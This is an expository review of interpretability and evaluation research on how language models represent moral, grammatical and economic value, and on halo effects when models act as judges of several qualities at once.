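On a single axis, good and bad are also opposite amounts of the same thing. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested this by finding the layers at which good and bad news affect a model's reply. The prompts came in sets of three. In one set, the user had just been accepted into, rejected from, or emailed about a dream PhD programme.

The experiment used activation patching, which replaces a model's hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from a run on another prompt. If patching in the state from a prompt containing "rejected" makes the reply to a neutral prompt less cheerful, that layer carries information about the bad news. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, patching had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers for bad news and 53% to 66% of the way through for good news.

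Venkatesh concludes that models process the two along different pathways. But, as Venkatesh acknowledges, "rejected" may be a more distinctive word than "accepted", and so easier to recognise early. The scoring may also have affected the result. Apart from "sorry", the words counted as negative replies were flat ones such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", so the test partly measured whether the model offered congratulations.

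A later study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), found a different order. It compared how easily 137 emotion words could be read from a model's hidden state at each layer. Positive words were easier to read in early layers and negative words in late ones, and word frequency didn't explain this. The pattern also appeared in models without chat training, so it doesn't depend on training chatbots to be cheerful. In a 27-billion-parameter model, positive words became readable only one or two layers before negative ones.

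The two studies measure different things, since a word can be readable in a layer that has little effect on the reply. Neither rules out a valence axis within a given layer, and in Claude, the representations of joy and sadness point in opposite directions about two-thirds of the way through its layers. But if good and bad form at different depths, a direction built at one layer may capture one end of valence better than the other. Steering a model away from "cruel" at that layer might then have quite different side effects from steering it towards "kind".

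## Moral, grammatical and economic value: the value entanglement experiment

Good qualities often appear together in ordinary text, so a model that links pleasant with true, or kind with beautiful, may only be repeating a real pattern. A cleaner test uses unrelated kinds of goodness. People call a deed good because it helps someone, a sentence good because it follows the rules of grammar, and a watch good partly because it sells for a high price. Describing a murder doesn't make a sentence less grammatical, so a model that rates the sentence as less grammatical for that reason isn't repeating a real pattern.

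Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ran this test on more than 30 models in *Value Entanglement*. They use the term "value entanglement" for any confusion between kinds of value that people distinguish.

### Seventeen actions in four versions

They began with 17 first-person sentences: seven about good deeds, seven about bad ones and three about neutral acts such as taking the lift. They made three faulty copies of each, adding errors each time. Native English speakers then rated the 68 sentences from −10 to +10, one group for morality and another for grammar, with 41 raters per sentence on each scale. One family looks like this:

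| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 0.83 | 8.56 |
| I donating my kidney save a stranger's life. | −3.71 | 9.53 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |

The grammar rating fell by almost 16 points, while the morality rating hardly changed. Across all 68 sentences, people's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.05.

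For economic value, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya kept the grammar intact and put an object in the background of each action. As the narrator donates the kidney, the nurse wears a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a far more expensive Patek Philippe. The models rated the object's value from −10 (close to $0) to +10 ($1,000,000 or more). The researchers compared these ratings with retail prices rather than human ratings, so this half of the study can't show whether people make the same mistake.

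This design solves a problem in Thorndike's study, where nobody knew how closely the cadets' real qualities were correlated. Here the real correlation is close to zero, so almost any correlation in a model's ratings is illusory halo.

### Which models confuse them

In Qwen2.5 7B, the ratings for morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22.

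The table shows how closely some of the models' ratings followed the quality they were asked about, and how closely they followed morality instead:

| Model | Grammar ratings with grammar | Grammar ratings with morality | Economic ratings with price | Economic ratings with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
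| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Because the qualities are nearly independent across the sentences, squaring the correlation between a quality and the ratings gives the share of the ratings' variance that the quality accounts for. In Qwen2.5 7B, grammar accounts for about 52% of the variance in the grammar ratings and morality for about 20%. In the economic ratings, morality accounts for 53% and price for 9%.

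The effect on grammar is small or absent in recent closed models, whose parameters are private. How recent or capable a model is may matter more than whether it is open, since GPT-3.5 is closed and has the largest effect in the table, while some open models, such as Qwen3 32B, have almost none. The effect on economic ratings is more widespread and also appears in small closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano.

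Across the models with known parameter counts, size barely correlated with the grammar effect (0.03) or the economic one (−0.08). But size can matter within a family. In Gemma 3, the link between economic ratings and morality falls from 0.89 to 0.14 as the model grows from 4 to 27 billion parameters, though the grammar effect stays the same. Models from the same family tend to behave alike, so Cho, Li and Leshinskaya suspect that training methods matter more than size.

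Ignorance of prices probably contributes to morality's influence on the economic ratings. A model that doesn't know what a Newgate wall clock costs may fall back on how nice the rest of the sentence is. The models that judged prices best showed almost no influence of morality, though this is partly because ratings that follow price closely have little room to follow anything else. Ignorance doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-4o mini judged prices less accurately than GPT-5.4 nano (0.48 against 0.61), but its errors were unrelated to morality.

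### Misreading the question

Some models may also have misunderstood which kind of value they were asked to rate. The economic prompt was to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", and both "value" and "good" have moral meanings. When Cho, Li and Leshinskaya added a definition of economic value as market price, independent of moral or emotional connotations, only 5 of the 19 models with a significant effect still showed one. When they added a definition of grammaticality, 6 of the 11 models with a significant effect still showed one.

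Asking the models to reason step by step before rating worked even better, leaving 4 of the 19 and none of the 11. So most of these models can distinguish the kinds of value, but don't do so reliably when they answer immediately. Time pressure had a similar effect on Finucane's participants.

Showing the models a few rated examples didn't help. In Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the correlation between grammar and morality ratings from 0.48 to 0.72. This may be partly because the example with the top grammar score was a cheerful sentence about children playing in a garden.

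### Rarity, brand names and pleasantness

Immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both be rare in the training text, in which case a model could simply be giving low ratings to improbable text. The usual measure of improbability is perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −0.59 with the grammar ratings but only −0.15 with the morality ratings. After a statistical adjustment for perplexity, the two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.49.

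Fame may confound the economic direction inside the models, because expensive brands may appear in text more or less often than cheap ones. So Cho, Li and Leshinskaya rebuilt that direction without brand names, using "famous painting" in place of "Banksy painting". The peak correlation between the sentences' moral and economic projections rose in all three models they checked. This control covers only the direction, because the sentences that the models rated still contained brand names.

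The control for pleasantness matters most for the good-bad axis, because that axis should respond to anything good or bad, not only to right and wrong. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote new sentences with no moral content, about events ranging from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They again varied the grammar and the background objects.

In the 11 models that had confused grammar with morality, grammar ratings correlated only weakly with pleasantness. The correlation averaged less than 0.2, compared with 0.37 for morality ratings, and was significant in only one model. It was positive in all 11, though, so there may be a general effect that is too weak to detect reliably with 68 sentences.

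Economic ratings followed pleasantness in 8 of the 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. Some small models therefore seem to rate an object as more valuable when anything pleasant surrounds it, as a good-bad axis predicts. The grammar ratings depended mostly on whether someone had done right or wrong.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya also tried to separate morality from pleasantness within one set of sentences by giving good deeds unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds pleasant ones. The two still correlated at 0.57 in the grammar set, so the separation was only partial. With pleasantness held constant, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings for morality and grammar correlated at 0.30.

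### Reversing the moral direction

To see where the confusion arises, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya built a direction for each kind of value. For moral value, they subtracted the average hidden state for 48 bad actions from the average for 48 good ones. They did the same with correct and incorrect sentences ("I go" and "I goes"), and with expensive and cheap things, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. The moral direction tracked people's ratings of 464 other scenarios, and none of the three directions tracked unrelated qualities such as the size of animals.

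In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the sentences' projections on the moral and grammatical directions peaked at 0.75 in one layer. In that layer, a sentence's position on the grammatical direction depended more on its morality than on its grammar.

They then reversed what the hidden state held along the moral direction while the model rated the sentences:

h′ = h − 2(h · d)d

This is the ablation formula with an added factor of 2. In the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and two other models gave similar results. The correlation of moral ratings with human ratings fell, as it should, from 0.92 to 0.68 on the 464 scenarios. Ratings of animal size and other control qualities didn't change.

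This is the best evidence that moral information causes the errors and doesn't merely accompany them. But the improvement is puzzling if the moral direction works in a simple way. Suppose that

economic rating = price + k × morality

Flipping the sign of morality changes the rating to price − k × morality, so the kidney donation would lower the rating of the nurse's watch by as much as it used to raise it. Since morality and price are unrelated across the sentences, the ratings would be exactly as inaccurate as before. Removing the moral component should have worked better than reversing it, but removal had no reliable effect even on moral ratings.

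Cho, Li and Leshinskaya aren't sure why, but suggest that models may store moral information redundantly. If the direction holds half of that information, removing it leaves the other half in place, while reversing it makes the two halves cancel. If so, a model has no single moral direction, and is even less likely to have a single direction for everything good.

The overlap begins before models learn to follow instructions. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, are poor at giving ratings, so Cho, Li and Leshinskaya compared projections instead. They found significant correlations between kinds of value in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of all three models. They suspect the overlap comes partly from text, where the word "good" describes deeds, sentences and objects alike.

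Later training can change the overlap a great deal. In one layer of Mistral Small 24B, the moral-economic correlations of the two versions differed by 1.31. Since correlations range from −1 to 1, one must have been positive and the other negative.

### Why the influence runs one way

Morality distorts ratings of grammar and price, but neither has much effect on ratings of morality. Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's morality ratings and at 0.06 with their grammar ratings, close to the 0.05 correlation between people's own morality and grammar ratings. The asymmetry is less complete inside the model, where grammar has a small but significant effect on moral projections in some late layers.

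An overlap between two directions works both ways, so this may look like a refutation of any shared axis. But the size of each effect also depends on how much the sentences vary. Let c be the cosine between the moral and grammatical directions, and suppose that sentences differ s times as much in morality as in grammar. If the model reads its ratings straight off the directions, and M and G are a sentence's morality and grammar on scales with a variance of 1, then

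grammar rating = G + csM

morality rating = sM + cG

Each row of the table reproduces the observed correlation of 0.46 between morality and the grammar ratings, but predicts a different effect in the other direction:

| Cosine c | Relative variation s | Morality's correlation with grammar ratings | Grammar's correlation with morality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
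| 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

If the cosine were 0.81, as in the toy model's collapse, bad grammar would make a kidney donation look much less moral. Only the last row comes close to the observed 0.06. So a modest overlap of about 0.16, similar to that between many of the semantic axes, can cause striking confusion if moral differences are much larger than grammatical ones inside the model. The puzzle about reversal suggests that real models are more complicated than this, but any account has to explain why the effect is so lopsided.

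The economic direction is harder to fit onto a good-bad axis. In early layers of Qwen2.5 7B, moral and economic projections correlated at 0.37, but in a middle layer the correlation was −0.80. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also had strong negative correlations in middle layers. In those layers, sentences about good deeds lay towards the cheap end of the economic direction, although the same models still rated objects near good deeds as more valuable. If "moral" and "expensive" both had fixed positive positions on one axis, the correlation couldn't change sign between layers.

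The examples behind the economic direction may contribute. The expensive things included a superyacht and a private island, and the cheap ones included a paper aeroplane and a rocking horse, so the direction might partly reflect a contrast between innocence and excess.

Researchers can't inspect the hidden states of closed models, so Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested OpenAI and Google embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In OpenAI's model, the sentences' positions on a grammatical direction correlated at 0.68 with people's morality ratings and only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. The researchers think closed chatbots may have the same overlap and correct for it before they answer. The evidence is indirect, because embedding models are separate products from the chatbots. OpenAI's embedding model also showed no link between morality and price.

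They also suspect that such overlaps explain why training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others. That would be more likely if the different kinds of moral wrong shared a direction.

### Shared structure among moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for a direction for each of the six in three of Ai2's small OLMo models. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier for each foundation to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones, and used its weights as the direction.

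In a middle layer of the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, and every pair was positive. If the directions overlapped equally, the first principal component would hold (1 + 5 × 0.26)/6, or 38%, of the variance, which matches the measured share. At a cosine of 0.81, it would hold 84%. The foundations therefore share something, but their directions are mostly distinct. During training, the average cosine rose to 0.34 within the first 5,000 steps and then slowly fell, so the model was gradually separating the foundations after that early rise.

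To check whether any six concepts would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Their average cosine was 0.013. Contrasting all six with the same pool of neutral sentences, instead of with matched twins, raised the average to 0.53.

A little geometry shows how unrelated concepts can appear to share an axis. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average vectors for two kinds of text and n the average for neutral text, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The two directions are p₁ − n and p₂ − n, and their cosine is

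(p₁ − n) · (p₂ − n) / (√2 × √2) = (n · n)/2 = 0.5

The two concepts have nothing in common, but their directions have a nonzero cosine because both start from the same point. With matched twins, each direction has its own starting point, and the cosine in this example falls to zero.

A careless contrast with neutral text can therefore make a "shared moral axis" look larger than it is. This may also have raised the average cosine of 0.62 in Reblitz-Richardson's check on a published set of moral scenarios, because that check used one shared neutral baseline. Reblitz-Richardson instead attributes the high figure to the small number of scenarios.

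The overlap of 0.26 also isn't evidence for a good-bad axis. Each direction runs from neutral text to morally charged text, so a rescue and a betrayal could both score high. The overlap might also reflect emotional intensity, since moral statements tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the control that would separate the two. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds evidence that such directions affect output, because steering along them shifted models' moral answers. The models also separated the foundations much as human-labelled text does.

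### Virtue and vice in the same domain

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, directly compared how models represent good and bad actions. They used crowdworkers' judgements of everyday actions to pick the clearest examples of five virtues and the five opposite vices, such as loyalty and betrayal. In each of 23 open models, they subtracted the overall average from the hidden states, averaged the results for each virtue and vice, and measured the cosine between each virtue and its opposite vice. If a model places virtues and vices at opposite ends of a good-bad axis, all five cosines should be negative.

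Peabody's reasoning about "thrifty" and "stingy" helps to interpret the results. A virtue and its opposite share a topic but differ in approval. If the virtue's vector is t + v and the vice's is t − v, with t at right angles to v, then the part that separates them, v, makes up (1 − cosine)/2 of each vector's squared length:

| Domain | Average cosine | Models with a positive cosine | Share that separates virtue from vice |
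|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 | 18% |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 | 35% |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 | 65% |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 | 78% |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 | 88% |

In most models, then, topic outweighs the difference between virtue and vice for authority and care, while the reverse is true for the other three domains. For example, obeying a teacher and defying one are close together, presumably because both involve teachers and rules. Only two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a variant of it, put virtue and vice on opposite sides in all five domains.

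The method may favour topic somewhat, because Li and colleagues averaged over all the words in each action, and most of those words describe its topic. That can't explain why authority and sanctity had such different results, since the method was the same for both.

Even the large negative cosines don't establish a general good-bad axis. The difference between loyalty and betrayal might be specific to that domain and largely unrelated to the difference between purity and degradation. A single axis would also require the direction from vice to virtue to be the same across domains, which comparisons within each domain can't test.

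## Language models as judges of several qualities at once

Researchers and companies now routinely have models score essays, summaries and chatbot replies for several qualities. "Score this essay for coherence" is itself a subjective instruction, so a judge that gives a generally good essay high marks for everything isn't telling the qualities apart. Most studies of side effects, including those that test ordinary instructions, also rely on model judges, so a halo effect in the judges could distort the results.

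A halo can also hide a side effect. Suppose an instruction makes a reply 1 point friendlier and 0.2 points less accurate, and the judge adds 0.3 points to every other score for each point of friendliness. Accuracy will then appear to rise by 0.1 points. But a halo can't easily make an increase in one good quality seem to lower another.

### Early scores from GPT-4

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) tested GPT-4 on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that experts and crowdworkers had rated for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. When GPT-4 scored all four qualities in one reply, its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores.

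Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. A model writes its reply one token at a time, so each score becomes part of the text that influences the next. When they varied the order in which GPT-3.5 scored the qualities, its coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when coherence came first (a rank correlation of 0.400) and less well when it came third (0.359) or fourth (0.368).

The 0.979 correlation is for one pair of qualities. The human correlation may be low partly because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with any others. Still, a correlation as close to 1 as GPT-4's means that its second score added almost nothing to its first.

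Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges to compare chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model, both overall and on five criteria. Across the chatbots, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness and 0.727 with safety, but only 0.114 with conciseness. The judges could prefer an answer without rating it as more concise, which a pure halo effect would rule out. Averaging each chatbot's scores over many answers also removes most of the noise, which makes the high correlations less surprising.

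Feuer and colleagues then altered the answers of the top-scoring chatbot. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered the chatbot's score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%. The overall verdict evidently depended far more on tone than on factual accuracy, so a judge's scores may not reflect what its users mean by "better".

Later models still give closely linked scores when they produce them together. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed how three commercial models had graded 3,041 student answers to computer science questions. The models returned scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology in a single output, and these scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. But students who cover the key concepts probably also tend to explain them well, and the instructors had given only overall grades, so the study can't separate the real correlation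 between these qualities from any that the models added.

### Removing real quality from the scores

Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit of essay scoring. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times, each time giving five scores in one short reply, one for each of the exam's official competencies.

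Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to predict each score. With Pₖ for the probability of the k-th score on the scale, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ any shift between the three rounds of scoring, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching score k from the one below. Severity needs its own term because the judges' average totals differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Severity is different from halo, because a judge that takes 20 points off every score can still distinguish between the competencies.

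Subtracting the predicted score from the actual one and dividing by the expected spread gives a residual for each competency. The judge's residual halo is the average correlation between these residuals over all ten pairs of competencies. It measures whether, for example, a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument.

A small example shows how this differs from a raw correlation. Suppose each score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the essay's real overall quality, the judge's general impression where it departs from that quality, and a part specific to the competency. Let Q, I and S be the variances of these parts, adding up to 1. The correlation between two scores is then

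raw: Q + I

residual: I / (I + S)

| | Real quality Q | General impression I | Specific part S | Raw correlation | Residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Judge B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

As with Thorndike's cadets, the raw correlation alone can't distinguish the two judges, but the residual correlation can.

In the audit, the raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. So every judge still showed some halo, but much less than one would infer from the raw correlations.

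### The comparison with people reverses

To test whether this was more halo than people show, Sunkavalli planned a comparison with trained raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The Brazilian essays were unsuitable because each had only one set of human scores, with no record of who gave them. The trained raters' residual halo averaged 0.148. The models' was 0.116 higher, just over the planned minimum difference of 0.10.

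But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages and on different scales. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score the English essays for the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the models and people together. The result reversed:

| English essay set | Models' median residual halo | Models' range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
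| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In both sets, no model exceeded the human rater with the larger halo. The audit therefore gives no good reason to think that model judges show more halo than trained people.

It doesn't establish that the models show less halo than human raters, either. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was unplanned and came after the first result was known. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. The same human raters had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when he analysed them together with the models.

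This is probably because the Rasch model has no outside measure of an essay's quality and estimates it from the ratings. With only two raters, each one's general impression makes up half of the average, so the Rasch model counts part of the halo as real quality. In the joint analysis, 11 of the 13 raters were language models. If the language models share an impression, it largely determines the quality estimates, and the human raters' departures from it look like halo.

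The size of this effect is easy to work out for an extreme case. Suppose all 13 raters have the same variances as judge B, the two people form independent impressions, and the 11 models share a single one. Ignoring random error in the averages, the residual correlations are:

| How real quality is estimated | For each person | For each model |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect outside measure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
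| The two people's average | 0.33 | – |
| The average of all 13 raters | 0.61 | 0.03 |

Every rater in this example has the same amount of halo, yet the joint analysis makes the models look almost free of it. Real models don't agree so completely, but even partial agreement would bias the comparison in their favour. The results for the Brazilian essays fit this explanation, since model scores also outnumbered human scores there, and the human scores had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than that of all but one model. A fairer comparison would use as many people as models, or an independent measure of each essay's quality.

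Other evidence that people show more halo than models is also tentative. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people and a model reviewed feedback to students, and the people's ratings of different qualities were more interdependent. But the comparison used 200 human reviews and 2,000 from the model and, like Zhao and colleagues' correlations, didn't control for real differences in quality.

### The same face with a beauty filter

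Researchers don't need to estimate real quality if they change only the general impression, as in the experiment with the warm and cold lecturer. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) did this with photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. A filter can't make someone more trustworthy, so any change in a judgement of trustworthiness is an error.

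Gulati and colleagues showed the photographs one at a time to seven open models that can process images and have 4 to 13 billion parameters. For each of 33 pairs of traits, such as confident and insecure, the model had to choose which one described the person. The researchers repeated every question with four arrangements of the options and three random seeds, then compared the answers for the filtered and original faces.

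The filter significantly changed each model's answers for most of the 33 pairs, from 28 in Microsoft's Phi 3.5 to all 33 in Mistral's Pixtral. These changes favoured the more attractive version, except for three pairs in DeepSeek's model and one in Qwen2.

This is the clearest evidence that models have an illusory halo, but the counts measure how widespread the effect is, not how large. With 924 images and repeated questions, even a small change can be statistically significant. Gulati and colleagues also deliberately included traits likely to show the effect, choosing words close in meaning to "attractive" or "ugly". A random list of traits might give lower counts.

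The filter also changed the models' answers for 74% of pairs of gender-stereotyped jobs, such as doctor and nurse, where neither answer is simply the good one. Five of the seven models judged men and women more differently when the faces were filtered. Some of the changes in trait judgments may therefore come from gender stereotypes rather than from a good-bad axis.

### What separate scoring fixes

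If anchoring causes part of the halo, asking about each quality in a separate prompt should reduce it, because the earlier scores aren't in the judge's context. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper models on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell in five of the six models. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges tended to give similar scores across qualities even when some were objectively weaker. This tendency was strong in creative writing and weaker but still present in role-play, where the judges scored each quality independently.

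Separate scoring may also explain why newer judges look so different from GPT-4 on the SummEval summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score one quality per prompt. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, to measure how closely the scores for different qualities matched. It averaged 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, close to the experts' 0.05 and far below the crowdworkers' 0.45.

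These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's correlation of 0.979, because α also falls if one quality consistently gets lower scores than another. Suppose a judge gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 for fluency and 3, 4 and 5 for consistency. The scores correlate perfectly, but α is slightly below zero. Both models scored fluency much lower than consistency, so a low α doesn't rule out a halo.

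The models also grouped the qualities differently from the experts. For the experts, coherence went with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43). Gemma's closest pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), for which the experts' α was −0.17. A judge can thus separate qualities about as sharply as an expert but still group them differently.

Haldar and colleagues also looked inside the models for features, recurring patterns of activity, that distinguished summaries experts had rated well from those rated badly. They compared lists of features from two halves of the data. Two lists for the same quality shared 86% of their features in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, while lists for different qualities shared 62% and 40%. The lists for different qualities might have differed somewhat even if the models had only a general sense of a good summary, because the experts' ratings determined which features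 went on each list. But simple classifiers trained on these features matched the experts better than the models' own scores did in seven of eight cases, so evidently a model's score for a quality leaves out some of what the model represents about it.

### What separate scoring can't fix

A judge asked about each quality in a separate prompt still reads the whole text each time, so it can form the same overall impression in every prompt. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a test of how far that impression determines the separate answers. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of replies. The models first chose the better reply overall and then, in separate prompts, chose which reply had more of each of 87 attributes. If the attribute answers simply followed the overall choice, two judges that preferred different replies would also disagree about which was clearer or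 more accurate.

Cao and colleagues left out two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the replies. Among the other 19, pairs of judges that chose different winners still gave the same answer about an attribute 85.9% of the time. For example, the judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts, but all 19 rated the same reply more specific. A judge can rate a reply more specific without rating it better, so agreement on such descriptive attributes is weaker evidence against a halo than agreement on attributes that imply praise or blame.

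Agreement was much lower for some of the attributes that mattered most to the verdict. It was 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer, where guessing would give 50%. The verdict may have affected how the judges rated these attributes, or the judges may have chosen different winners because they disagreed about the facts. The analysis also excluded answers that changed when the replies swapped places, which leaves out uncertain cases, where a general impression might have the most influence.

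Judges also weigh attributes differently when reaching an overall verdict, so if they have a good-bad axis, they don't all have the same one. When Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute contributed to each judge's verdicts, the weights correlated at only 0.609 between judges on average. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. Listing the criteria in the prompt didn't reliably bring the weights closer to the intended ones.

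Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt also leaves errors that several judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a classifier built for this kind of judgment with three language models, which scored texts both one criterion at a time and on all criteria at once. On all seven sets of texts with graded scores, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, whichever method the language models used. For learners' essays scored one criterion at a time, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 with the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Noise in the labels could explain part of the gap. But judges that share errors can't reliably check one another for a halo, and their agreement would also make them look better in an analysis like Sunkavalli's.

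Human labels have the same weakness if the raters didn't separate the qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch note that in HelpSteer2, a widely used collection of rated chatbot replies, the labels for correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94. Some of this correlation is real, because correct replies tend to be more helpful. But if the raters let helpfulness influence their view of correctness, a judge that kept the two apart would match their labels less well than one that made the same mistake.

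## The thesaurus experiment: enthusiastic articles that turn dishonest

Jones and colleagues tested instructions directly, whereas most of the experiments so far changed a model's vectors or asked a model to rate something. The team asked two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, for text with a particular quality, and looked for other qualities that changed in ways people wouldn't expect.

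Jones and colleagues wanted to compare the operational semantics of different phrases, meaning what each phrase does to a model's output. If "enthusiastic" makes an article about cats livelier but also less truthful, both changes are part of the phrase's operational semantics, regardless of its dictionary definition. A table of which phrases change the output in similar ways is a kind of thesaurus. The method is called the thesaurus error detector, or TED, because it looks for entries that people would reject.

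### Turning an instruction into a vector

The two tasks in the study gave 27,084 pairs of phrases. Testing each pair on 100 prompts would have taken 2.7 million comparisons, so the researchers first used a calculation that needed less compute to find promising pairs.

GPT-4 wrote 100 ethical questions, such as "Why is it okay for a company to test its products on animals?" Each model answered them and edited its answers, for example to make them more witty. Jones and colleagues then replaced the request for wit with a bare "Edit RESPONSE" and calculated how probable the witty edit was after that instruction.

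A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to some numbers would increase a result fastest. Here the result was the logarithm of the witty edit's probability, and the numbers were the vector for the word "Edit":

e(witty) = average over the 100 questions of ∇ log p(witty edit | bare instruction)

Moving the vector for "Edit" slightly in this direction should make the model edit a little more as if someone had asked for wit. Averaging the gradients from different questions reduces the influence of any one question, although these gradients were already very similar for the 25 phrases that Jones and colleagues checked.

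They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of phrases. For Llama 3, they counted two phrases as similar if the cosine was at least 0.98 and as dissimilar if it was below −0.5. For Mistral, the thresholds were 0.93 and −0.1. They chose the most extreme thresholds that still left some pairs.

Cosines can't capture one-way effects, though. In Jones and colleagues' example, editing a text to be "intelligent" always makes it more engaging, but the reverse isn't true.

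### What people expect

To find out which similarities would surprise people, Jones and colleagues recruited ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They chose workers whose answers to a trial question showed careful reasoning and no sign of AI use. The workers then said whether it would be expected, unexpected or neither if, for example, someone asked for prose to be more professional and it came out more disrespectful.

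Three workers labelled each pair, and the label counted only if all three agreed. To save money, they labelled only the 1,260 pairs that the models' vectors had marked as similar or dissimilar. A pair counts as a failure if the vectors and the workers disagree:

| | Workers expect the change | Workers find the change unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar vectors | No failure | Unexpected side effect |
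| Dissimilar vectors | Inadequate update | No failure |

If a model makes a text insulting when asked to make it "light-hearted", that would be an unexpected side effect. Failing to add detail when asked to make a text "thorough" would be an inadequate update.

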